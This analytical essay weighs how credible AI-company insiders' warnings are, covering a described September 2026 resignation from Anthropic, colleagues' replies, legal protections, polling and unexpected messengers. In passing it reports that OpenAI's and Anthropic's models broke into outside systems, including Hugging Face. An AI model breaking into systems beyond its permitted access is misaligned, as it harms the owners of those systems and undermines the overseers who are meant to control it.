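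The calculation treats all exits as alike, so it understates the evidence from one that comes with detailed claims or a large personal sacrifice. Few people would give up 85% of their family's wealth on a whim, so the 0.1% is probably too high for an exit like Kokotajlo's. A listener should ask how many people would have taken the same step if there were no danger.

Counting departures from the group that knows most also helps. Kokotajlo told Sharon Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained by August 2024. If each of the 30 had a 15% chance of leaving for ordinary reasons, the probability of losing 14 or more would be about 1 in 26,000. If that chance was 30%, the probability would be about 1 in 25.

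Either way, something unusual was probably happening to the team, but people may have left for reasons other than fear of AI. OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team, and people tend to leave when their employer loses interest in their work. Kokotajlo, who supplied the count, said he couldn't speak for everyone's reasons. The figure is better evidence for Leike's complaint about priorities than for any particular estimate of the risk.

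Seniority is useful for a similar reason. A chief scientist sees more than a new recruit does, and there are so few chief scientists that chance alone is unlikely to produce an alarmed one. Agreement among people who stay can be even better evidence, since they have no resignation to justify and their colleagues can contradict them. But their incentives matter too. In November 2023 the vast majority of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit unless Altman returned, and Platformer points out that a more commercial OpenAI would make their equity worth millions. The 2026 letter asked for something that could eventually slow the signers' companies down, so greed explains it less well.

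### How audiences judge whistleblowers

Whistleblowers ask their listeners to value fairness to the public above loyalty to a group, and not everyone does. In *The Whistleblower's Dilemma and the Fairness–Loyalty Tradeoff* (2013), the psychologists Adam Waytz, James Dungan and Liane Young found that people who valued fairness over loyalty were more willing to report wrongdoing. Participants who had just written about the importance of fairness were also more willing than those who had written about loyalty. The study measured willingness to report, not opinions of whistleblowers, but it suggests why people may disagree about whether a whistleblower is courageous or disloyal.

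People can consider a whistleblower both useful and guilty. In a June 2013 Pew poll about Edward Snowden's leak of secret documents on government surveillance, 49% of Americans said the leak served the public interest and 44% said it harmed it, yet 54% wanted the government to prosecute him. Calling Snowden disloyal did little to stop people from believing the leak, because he had taken documents. An AI employee who offers only an opinion lacks that protection, because anyone who attacks the employee's character also attacks the evidence.

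Former colleagues may react differently from the public to an employee who resigns. Matthew Hornsey and his colleagues found that Australians took criticism of Australia better from another Australian than from a foreigner, largely because they thought the Australian meant it constructively. In a later experiment, Australians were no more tolerant of criticism from foreigners who had lived in Australia than from those who hadn't. If companies work the same way, colleagues may be less receptive to an employee's criticism after he resigns because they now see him as an outsider, even though he knows as much as before.

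Audiences may also overestimate how many employees would speak out about a danger. In *To Defy or Not to Defy* (2012), Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange asked 149 students to write a statement persuading friends to take part in a frightening and unethical experiment. About 77% complied, 14% refused, and only 9% reported it to an ethics committee. When the researchers described the same situation to other students, nearly two-thirds predicted that they would report it. People who make this mistake will reason that if AI were dangerous, far more employees would have spoken out. Most employees' silence is some evidence that AI is safe, but much weaker evidence than these people think.

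### New ventures, grievances and reasons to stay

Critics often point to what people did after leaving, but the interests this gave them are mostly a poor explanation for why they left or spoke out. Leike and Markov went to a competitor, Sutskever started one, and Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts get more attention when people are worried. These interests are real, but someone with Leike's skills could have moved to Anthropic without insulting his old employer, and Kokotajlo gave up a well-paid job and risked his equity before his forecasts were famous.

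Leaving a company does not always end an employee's financial interest in it. Fortune (2026) interviewed a former OpenAI researcher named Ho who had just founded his own company but still worried about his OpenAI equity, which he couldn't yet sell and which made up a huge part of his net worth. He would lose money if the public turned against OpenAI, so any criticism he made of the company would be more credible because it went against his interest, and there would be some reason to doubt his praise.

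A grievance is harder to assess, because the events that cause it can also justify the warning. If a company ignores its safety staff, they have reason both to be angry and to warn others. The best test is whether the person raised the concern before the quarrel. Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities "for quite some time", though only his colleagues could confirm this.

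Many worried employees think they can do more good by staying. They can argue for safer training methods, notice problems early and influence executives who would ignore an outsider. A public fight might make those executives see every safety researcher as a troublemaker. The argument for leaving is that their presence reassures politicians that somebody is dealing with the problem. Kokotajlo still thinks he probably did some good at OpenAI, but he wishes he had left sooner.

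Continued employment is weak evidence that a person feels safe, because some worried people stay. In the 2026 letter, more than a thousand people expressed concern about work they were still doing. When the most worried people leave, the remaining staff are calmer on average, even if nobody has changed their mind and the danger is the same. Kokotajlo told Goldman that what counts as a reasonable view inside a company depends on what the majority thinks and on people's incentives.

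### Legal protection and the price of speaking

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives the "Right to Warn" signatories part of what they wanted. It forbids developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who reports a concern monthly updates on what they are doing about it.

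The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who happens to notice a problem may not qualify. It applies to reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company, not to posts on X or newspaper interviews. An employee who reveals confidential information to the public takes much the same risk as in 2024. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It also protects former workers and, under some conditions, people who go public, but only when they report a breach of the law.

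Legal protection for whistleblowers makes each warning a weaker sign of sincerity, because speaking is less risky. It also makes warnings more common and silence more informative. Suppose that without protection, an employee with the relevant knowledge would report a real danger with probability 0.1 and a false one with probability 0.005. A report would then raise a listener's belief in the danger from 10% to 69%, while silence would lower it only to 9%. If protection raises those probabilities to 0.5 and 0.05, a report raises the belief to 53% and silence lowers it to under 6%. Listeners are also five times as likely to hear about a real danger.

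Whistleblower reports under California's SB 53 mostly go to officials and managers, and other people will hear the warnings only if the reports become public. From January 2027, the state's attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of the reports each year.

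## The resignation of Jacob Coxon in September 2026

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic that day. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked earlier, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". By the morning of 13 September, the first post had 169 million views, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Jan Leike's resignation post in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's letter in February 2026 about 1 million.

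These three departures are the nearest thing to a natural experiment on how much weight an insider's warning carries. The employees left the same two companies with similar fears, and one of them got about 28 times as many views as the next. But the cases differed in many other ways, and views measure attention, not belief. X counts a view whenever a post appears on a screen, so the total can include the same person several times and people who scrolled past without reading.

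### What Coxon claimed

Coxon had spent three years working on pretraining at the two companies. He expected that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything", transform any field overnight and acquire real power, and he said that some of the people developing them thought AI could threaten human life by the end of the decade (Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026)). He wrote that executives expressed their fear privately but chose sensible-sounding words for the press. He thought the remedy might have to include a temporary ban on making models more capable.

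Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon considered the companies' safety work too weak for the competitive pressure around it, but did not call it fake. In his account, researchers saw the hazards and carried on because they believed a competitor would go faster if they stopped.

Coxon published no documents and described no new incident, so most of what he said was judgment that readers had to take on trust. But his colleagues could confirm or deny his claim about what people at the companies privately believed.

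### The colleagues who stayed

Within hours, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

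Two other safety researchers at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed the account, and Benton called it "broadly accurate". At OpenAI, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that the moment called for "extreme caution", and two safety staff members said the companies should slow down.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he shared Coxon's concern about AI that improves itself but said that pacing did not mean halting training. The next day, he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. paddo concludes that the two men agreed about the danger but disagreed about what to do.

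These replies are strong evidence for Coxon's claim about private beliefs, but much weaker evidence that the beliefs are right. People often go into alignment research because AI worries them, so it is not very surprising that the person leading it at Anthropic is worried, and nobody can check his personal estimate of 10%. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan deserves more weight, because he was describing the state of his own field, which he knows well, and what he said reflected badly on him and his employer.

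### How legislators reacted

Members of Congress responded within a day. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, said AI companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports. Representative Ted Lieu renewed his call for an AI kill switch, and Representative Don Beyer hoped such warnings would persuade colleagues to regulate AI broadly and quickly. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and invited other senators to a briefing. A week later, Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were rules, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

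Lichtenberg reports that a former Treasury minister in Britain called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and that a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models.

Several of these politicians wanted tougher rules before they heard of Coxon. Sanders was already drafting his bill, and Lieu had been promoting the kill switch for some time. The most surprising response came from Ted Cruz, a Republican senator and one of the loudest advocates of beating China in AI, who called the risks "scary as hell" and said guardrails were needed.

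By early December neither country had enacted a pause or a ban, and Amodei was still asking for federal legislation. The public alarm may have contributed to Anthropic's six-week delay, which he announced in a sequel to his September essay.

### Attacks on Coxon and Hubinger

Critics said Coxon had worked at Anthropic only briefly. Axios called him a "low-level" employee of four months. According to other accounts, he joined in July, and some critics said he stayed six weeks. He had also worked on making models more capable rather than on safety.

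These are reasonable objections to his expertise. A pretraining researcher can see how quickly models are improving and hear how colleagues talk about it, but is less able to judge whether a safety method will work. Still, he had spent most of his three years at OpenAI, the other company he accused, and his short time at Anthropic mattered less once people who had been there longer confirmed what he said about it.

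Leaving so early also cost Coxon money. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he resigned two months before his stock options would have vested, when the company was about to go public. He said he was leaving the industry, so nobody could accuse him of helping a new employer. Both facts make it more likely that he meant what he said, but they are not evidence that he forecasts well.

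Sceptics also noticed that the *Wall Street Journal* had published an exclusive story quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and that three AI policy accounts shared the post within 15 minutes. paddo regards this as an ordinary press embargo. The planning probably helped the post spread, but it is no evidence against him, because a sincere person would want publicity as much as an insincere one.

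Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people saw Hubinger's statement, made weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, as either a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing. The accusations contradict each other, and the second doesn't fit his words well. An advertiser might say that a product is frighteningly powerful, but would be unlikely to add that the company has no plan for controlling its successors. Anthropic's official statement, which described its safeguards as among the strongest in the industry, reads much more like advertising.

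Coxon denied that the fears he described were a "marketing stunt". The denial is weak evidence by itself, since a marketer would say the same. It is stronger evidence that he gave up his unvested options, and with them his chance to profit from a successful share sale.

### Why this post and not the others

The three resignations differed in several ways that could explain the gap in attention:

| | Leike, May 2024 | Sharma, February 2026 | Coxon, September 2026 |
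|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team | Led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team | Pretraining researcher |
| Senior colleagues publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone | None reported | None reported | Yes |
| Public opposition to data centres | Hardly measured | Becoming a majority | More than 70% opposed one nearby |
| AI models had recently broken into outside systems | No | No | Yes |
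| Views | 6.1 million | About 1 million | 169 million in five days |

Coxon was a junior employee, while Leike and Sharma had both led teams. Yet Coxon's resignation had more effect than theirs and, in Lichtenberg's judgment, more than even Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google. One case can't show that status is irrelevant, especially since the public was much less worried when Hinton spoke in 2023. But status can't be the main influence on public attention if a change of circumstances can put a junior employee so far ahead of the most famous scientist in the field. Status may matter more for influence on governments, which a view count doesn't measure.

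Status could still explain the post's reach if Hubinger's support was what drew attention. Axios said his support made the warning "vastly more explosive", and paddo attributes the post's success mainly to confirmation from inside the companies. The timing is consistent with this explanation, because Stanciuc's article quoted Hubinger's reply at 12:33 a.m. in California, only hours after Coxon's first post, so most of the 169 million views probably came after the reply. But nobody has published hourly figures that would show whether views jumped after he replied.

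The July letter from more than 1,100 employees counts against this explanation. Amodei and two chief scientists signed it, far more senior confirmation than Coxon received on his first night. It also appeared after the Hugging Face break-in, when the public was already angry about data centres, but it produced nothing like the same political response. Senior support, recent incidents and public anger together were therefore not enough to produce that response.

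Plain language seems the best explanation of why Coxon did better than the July letter. That letter and Sharma's resignation letter were both vague about the danger, whereas Coxon accused two named companies of gambling with people's lives, and Hubinger said that AI could kill all humans. A blunt accusation from one person who has just quit is also an easier story to tell than a joint request for research. Bluntness can't explain Coxon's whole lead, though, since Hinton has been blunt for years.

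Anger about data centres and jobs probably created a large potential audience. Lichtenberg notes that Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup all dated the turn against data centres to February and March 2026, when opinion shifted from a roughly even three-way split to majority opposition. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports that 49% of US adults opposed and 21% supported new data centres in their area at that time. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction.

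People also worried about jobs. In a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 adults that ended on 2 April, 64% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States and 7% expected an increase. People who already resented AI companies had a reason to share an insider's accusation against them, whatever they thought about superintelligence. Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning, which may have been a few months too early.

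The summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, announced about a week apart, had probably made loss of control easier to imagine, as they did for Engagious' focus groups. Readers who knew about the break-ins had less need to rely on Coxon's word.

### Attention that feeds on itself

The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the term "availability cascade" for a process in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. Repetition makes a fear easier to call to mind, so people judge it more likely and repeat it themselves. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a mistaken one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right.

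A simple calculation shows how a cascade can exaggerate small advantages. Suppose each view of a post leads, on average, to r further views, because some readers share it and others write about it. If r is less than 1, then:

total views = initial views / (1 − r)

A post that starts with 1 million views reaches 5 million if r is 0.8 and 100 million if r is 0.99. An increase of less than a quarter in how readily the post spreads makes its audience 20 times as large. This model leaves out a lot, including that a popular post eventually runs out of new readers, but it shows why the 28-fold gap between Coxon and Leike does not imply a 28-fold difference in credibility. A well-timed newspaper story and a startling reply from a colleague could have been enough to produce the gap.

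The reposts also suggest that Coxon's post did not move individual readers unusually strongly. It had 164,000 reposts by 13 September, about one for every 1,000 views. Sharma's letter had about 5,000 in its first two days, or one for every 200 views. Sharma's readers were about five times as likely to repost, perhaps because most of them already followed AI safety. Coxon's post reached far beyond that group through news coverage, replies and X's recommendations.

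According to paddo, the blogger thezvi called the episode a "preference cascade", in which people who already hold a belief keep quiet about it until others speak. In an availability cascade, by contrast, people acquire a belief from hearing it so often. Hubinger and his colleagues fit the pattern of a preference cascade, since they were reporting views they had held for some time. Much of the public may fit it too, because surveys had found widespread fear of extinction long before Coxon resigned.

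### Polls before and after

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 US adults, in which 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) surveyed 3,008 registered voters three months before Coxon resigned and found a much lower figure.

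Politico's poll was the first major one after Coxon's post. Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for it from 13 to 15 September, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on 30 September.

| Poll | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News and YouGov, October 2025 | "Somewhat" or "very" likely that AI would destroy humanity | 53% |
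| The Argument, 29 May to 3 June 2026 | Likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico, 13 to 15 September 2026 | At least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September 2026 | "Very" or "somewhat" concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

The wording of the questions explains the gap between The Argument's 27% and Politico's 63% better than Coxon's resignation does. A person can see a moderate risk of something without considering it likely, and can be somewhat concerned about a threat they think improbable. Comparing only the polls' percentages would also suggest that fear of extinction halved between October 2025 and June 2026, which is hard to believe when other measures of concern about AI were rising.

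Politico's detailed answers are compatible with no change. Seventeen percent called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% a moderate one. If everyone in the first group and about half of the second would have called extinction "likely", the total would match The Argument's 27%.

Small changes in wording matter in other polls too. When YouGov asked whether people were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, without naming AI, 41% said they were. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Harming people is much less severe than destroying humanity, so this result can't extend the series either.

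The best comparison comes from Quinnipiac, which asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. In September 53% said more harm and 34% said more good, which Quinnipiac described as little changed since its poll of 30 March. The general view of AI had barely moved, even though tens of millions of people had probably seen Coxon's warning by September and the companies had admitted to the summer's break-ins. However, the question concerns daily life, and a person could become much more afraid of extinction while still finding a chatbot useful for writing emails.

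Other surveys show worry increasing, but over periods too long to isolate the effect of one week. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, from 45% to 44%. In August, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported that concern about AI had been growing for years. Any rise after 8 September would therefore have to exceed the existing trend before anyone could attribute it to Coxon.

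Before he resigned, 75% of Americans in YouGov's spring survey wanted more regulation of AI. After the post, Politico found that 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted it to continue. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. No earlier poll with the same questions shows whether these shares had grown.

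Coxon may have changed how much people cared about extinction more than how likely they thought it was. In The Argument's survey, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks such a danger stays theoretical until people see its effects, and that opinion can then move fast. Asking voters again in September to name their most important issues would have tested whether Coxon made them care more.

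To measure Coxon's effect on belief, a pollster would have needed to ask the same question just before and just after 8 September. Two polls of about 1,600 people each could usually have detected a change of five percentage points. Even then, the polls could not have separated Coxon's effect from the effects of Hubinger, Amodei's essay and continuing news about the Hugging Face break-in. Asking people whether they had heard of Coxon would have helped only a little, because those who had would tend to be people who already followed AI.

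No published poll appears to have asked whether people had heard of Coxon or believed him. The closest is a Politico poll that asked about AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill everyone. About half of Americans said these leaders genuinely believed their warnings, and 26% said the warnings were marketing to make AI products seem more powerful or important. Two weeks later, only 24% told Quinnipiac they had a lot of or some trust in the leaders of AI companies. If both figures are right, at least a quarter of Americans think AI leaders are sincere about the danger but don't trust them.

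## Unexpected messengers and celebrities

Ted Cruz's call for guardrails after Coxon resigned was striking because he usually argues that America must beat China in AI. He was a counter-stereotypical messenger, someone whose group the audience expects to take the opposite view. Listeners can usually attribute a political statement to group loyalty, as when an environmentalist warns about the climate. They can't do this when a speaker contradicts his own side, so his words carry extra weight, as a statement against interest does.

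### Republicans who correct climate misinformation

The political scientists Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs describe a well-known experiment on unexpected messengers in The Monkey Cage's *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science* (2018). They recruited 1,338 people online, who all read a short article in which a Republican senator called climate regulation "alarmist" and said the science was unsettled. Three of the four groups also read a correction saying that scientists agree humans are warming the planet. The wording was nearly identical, but one group's correction came from climate scientists, another's from Democratic politicians and the third's from Republican politicians.

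Republicans and independents were most likely to accept the correction when it came from Republicans. On whether climate change is a serious problem, the Republican version did up to 15% better than the scientists'. Even Democrats agreed more with the science after hearing it from a Republican than from a Democrat. In UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change*, Benegal and Scruggs suggest that Republicans who say such things surprise people and risk being punished for it. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, lost his primary in 2010 after calling for action on climate change.

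The 15% is the largest of several comparisons, and only about a fifth of the participants were Republicans, so roughly 70 Republicans saw each version. An earlier pilot with 970 people had less clear results. Republicans in the pilot rated their belief in climate change at 7.6 out of 10 after a Republican's correction, 7.2 after a scientist's and 6.4 after no correction. Groups that small would often differ by 0.4 by chance. Among independents, the scientist's correction worked slightly better than the Republican's.

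The Republican politicians in the main experiment were also quoting scientists, so the result shows who can best pass on an expert finding, not that a politician's own opinion carries more weight than an expert's.

*The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (2021) reports less encouraging results from a survey experiment on climate change, COVID-19 and vaccines. Some corrections in the experiment cited a scientific consensus and were endorsed by politicians from one party. Endorsement by the reader's own party made these corrections no more effective than a plain one. Readers found corrections endorsed by the other party less credible, and these may even have backfired. The experiment was not a direct replication of Benegal and Scruggs's, but it is a good reason not to treat their result as a general rule.

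Matthew Goldberg and colleagues tried a similar idea in a real campaign. According to Scimex's *Clue Republicans in on climate change with the carrot, not stick*, they spent a month showing online videos about climate change to conservative voters in two competitive congressional districts, using speakers likely to appeal to them. They compared 1,600 surveys from before and after the campaign. The Journalist's Resource reports that belief in and concern about global warming rose, mainly because Republicans changed their minds, but nobody measured how long the change lasted. The campaign tailored the message as well as the messenger, so the results don't show how much the speakers contributed.

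Any effect of using an unexpected or celebrity messenger is probably modest. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten popular climate messages on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none of the ten increased donations to environmental causes. The study varied the message and not the speaker, but a new speaker would have to be remarkably persuasive to do much better.

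### Surprise and shared identity

When a Republican talks to other Republicans about climate change, they trust him because the message is surprising coming from him and he seems to have no partisan reason for it. They also like him because he is one of them. Carpenter and Cruz (2026) study this shared identity in *Oneness With the Source as a Means of Reducing Motivated Reasoning*, where a feeling of "oneness" may make conservatives less resistant to a climate message from another conservative.

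Democrats who hear the same Republican may find his message surprising, but they don't share his party. In Benegal and Scruggs's experiment, surprise alone was enough to make him more effective with them than a fellow Democrat. In the 2021 experiment, people found speakers from the other party less credible. Nobody has established which result is more typical. This matters a great deal for AI because campaigners hope that one unexpected ally will impress everyone.

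The two advantages can also conflict. The more often a speaker contradicts his group, the less the group sees him as a member. Inglis's disagreement with his party made him a surprising messenger, but it also lost him the support of Republican voters in his district.

A listener may also share one identity with a speaker and another with the speaker's opponent, and so have a reason to side with each. Catholic Republicans were in this position when Pope Leo XIV disagreed with President Trump and Vice President Vance about the war in Iran. When YouGov (2026) asked Americans in April whom they agreed with more about the war, Catholics chose Leo by 42% to 31%, but Republicans chose Trump and Vance by 66% to 10%.

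### The October 2025 superintelligence statement

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The Institute had clearly sought signatories well beyond AI research. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* lists the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Susan Rice, who worked for Presidents Obama and Biden, and Paolo Benanti, a friar who advises the Pope on AI. Prince Harry, his wife Meghan, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had been America's most senior military officer, also signed.

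More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, eventually signed the open letter. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

The Institute released a poll alongside the statement. Futurism's *Steves Unite* reports that about 64% of respondents thought nobody should build superintelligence until it was provably safe or controllable, and 73% wanted robust regulation. They answered before the list of signatories was public, so the signatories can't have influenced them. The poll is evidence that the statement's position was already popular, which left the famous signatories less room to change opinion. The signatories may still have made people care more about a view they already held, or made politicians less afraid to express it.

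How surprising a signature is depends on who sees it. Bannon's regular listeners like him, but he had attacked Silicon Valley for years, so they would have found his signature natural. Many liberals would have been more surprised, but they tend to loathe him. Probably few people both identified with him and were surprised that he signed. Rice has the same problem, with the political sides reversed.

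### Whether a mixed list looks like a stunt

Much of the press coverage focused on the unusual mix of people involved. Futurism's headline joked about Bannon and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak sharing a first name, and *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025) led with the royal couple. A sceptic could say that the organisers chose people for their novelty, and that a prince's opinion of superintelligence is worth no more than anyone else's.

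Readers also see only the people who agreed to sign. Suppose the organisers approach 40 prominent conservatives, each of whom would have a 5% chance of signing even if superintelligence were harmless. The chance of at least one signature is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. One unexpected name on a long list is therefore much weaker evidence than the same person speaking up unprompted.

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, also worries about popular campaigning in general. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he argues that a badly run popular movement could ruin the credibility of the AI safety community's experts, which he considers one of the community's strongest assets.

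The Future of Life Institute replies that the mix of signatories is a sign that Republicans and Democrats both want rules for AI. In its newsletter, it asked who would have predicted that Bannon and Rice would sign the same letter. Ben Cumming, its head of communications, made a similar argument about a later declaration of AI policy priorities, whose supporters included Bannon, Beck, Bernie Sanders and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader.

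The variety of signatories is a good reply to someone who thinks AI safety is a left-wing or right-wing cause, because people who disagree about nearly everything else are unlikely to have signed out of loyalty to the same party. It also makes sense for non-experts to sign a statement that demands public consent, since they are part of the public. But the list adds little evidence that superintelligence would be dangerous, because most of the celebrities and politicians presumably relied on scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton for that judgment.

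The signatories may not have had the same danger in mind. The concerns listed in the statement ranged from the loss of jobs and civil liberties to extinction. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that the movement's new allies don't necessarily share its most extreme fears, which makes a broad coalition easier to assemble but less informative.

### Pope Leo XIV

Pope Leo is popular and has no AI product to sell. Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably* (2026) puts his favourable rating among American Catholics at 78%. He was also the best-liked public figure in a poll of all Americans, where his favourable ratings exceeded his unfavourable ones by 37 points, according to National Catholic Reporter's *Poll finds pope has high favorability rating after AI encyclical* (2026).

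Pope Leo XIV's main statement on AI is *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), an encyclical, or formal letter on Church teaching, about work, truth, war and human dignity. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) criticizes him for not mentioning artificial general intelligence or the catastrophes that leading scientists fear, though a Vatican document had discussed both in January 2025. Häggström, in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, was willing to forgive other faults for the sake of an alliance against reckless AI development, but considered this omission worse. Anyone who counted the encyclical as a warning about extinction in May 2026 was therefore mistaken.

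Leo came much closer in September, after Trump had called fears of AI going rogue a "hoax". A reporter on the papal plane asked Leo what the United States and China should do about catastrophic risks. He replied that the experts' concerns were not "fake news" and that people should take them seriously (Winfield, *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not ‘fake news’*). He added that he was not panicking: "I sleep at night." In October he said that AI "must be disarmed", but he was mainly asking governments to ban autonomous weapons (Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*).

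Leo vouched for the experts without claiming to be one, so his remarks should hardly change the mind of someone who has already heard from the experts. They could matter to a Catholic who distrusts scientists but trusts the Pope. At the encyclical's launch, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah gave another reason to listen to Leo. He said that ambition and competition put pressure on people in the industry, so it needs critics outside those incentives (The Catholic Herald (2026)).

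However, PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI* (2026) points out that by inviting Olah, the Vatican was hosting an AI company while publishing a text critical of AI companies. The Vatican saw the invitation as part of a decade of talks with Silicon Valley, but a suspicious listener could think Anthropic was using the Pope's reputation to improve its own.

In a poll shortly after the launch, reported in YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more* (2026), 1,604 Americans read statements adapted from Leo and from prominent AI leaders and critics, without learning who had made them. 83% agreed with Leo's statement that AI does not know what love, work or friendship mean. People who disliked him agreed with his statements about as often as people who liked him. National Catholic Reporter described this as agreement with Pope Leo, but respondents didn't know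 the statements were his. To find out whether his name made people more or less likely to agree, YouGov would have needed a second group that saw it.

The same poll included Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence. 22% of respondents agreed and 50% disagreed. His name didn't appear in this question either, so his lack of a degree and the hats he wears can't explain the disagreement. Respondents were rejecting the claim itself, and a more respectable messenger might not have persuaded them.

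Leo's disagreement with Trump could also limit his appeal. If Republicans come to see AI as another quarrel between the two men, many may side with Trump, as they did over Iran.

### Military and national security figures

A general who worries about losing control of AI is an unexpected messenger, because many people expect generals to want the most powerful weapons before an enemy gets them. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) describes a survey by IST, an American security think tank, whose respondents included retired generals, former under secretaries and former senior staff of the National Security Council. More than half said that the risk of people losing control of AI and suffering a catastrophe was at or above the level they considered acceptable.

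That answer is less alarming than it sounds, because it depends on how much risk each person considers acceptable. Someone who would accept no more than a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe could give that answer and still think a catastrophe very unlikely. The 111 respondents were also not a random sample of security officials, and 93% had already worked on AI policy. However, they were not reacting to the news that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, because IST closed the survey on 15 July, just before that news came out.

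Security officials know how adversaries behave and how organisations fail under pressure, but this gives them little insight into whether an AI would develop goals of its own. Biological weapons seem closer to their expertise, and 70% said AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing them. Melissa Hopkins, a health-security specialist who contributed to the project, was surprised to find more agreement among the officials than among people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. The officials may know more about people who want such weapons, or the biologists may know more about how hard it is to make one. A listener who can't tell which explanation is right should not treat the 70% as an expert consensus.

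### What celebrities add

Actors and musicians who warn about AI usually have no expertise in it, and their audience has no particular reason to be surprised by the warning, but they are famous and well liked. In *Can Celebrity Endorsements Affect Political Outcomes?*, Craig Garthwaite and Timothy Moore (2013) estimated that Oprah Winfrey's support won Barack Obama about a million votes in the 2008 Democratic primaries, by comparing places where her magazine and recommended books sold well with places where they didn't. But Democrats were choosing between candidates with similar policies, and a celebrity can settle a choice like that more easily than convince someone that AI could end the world.

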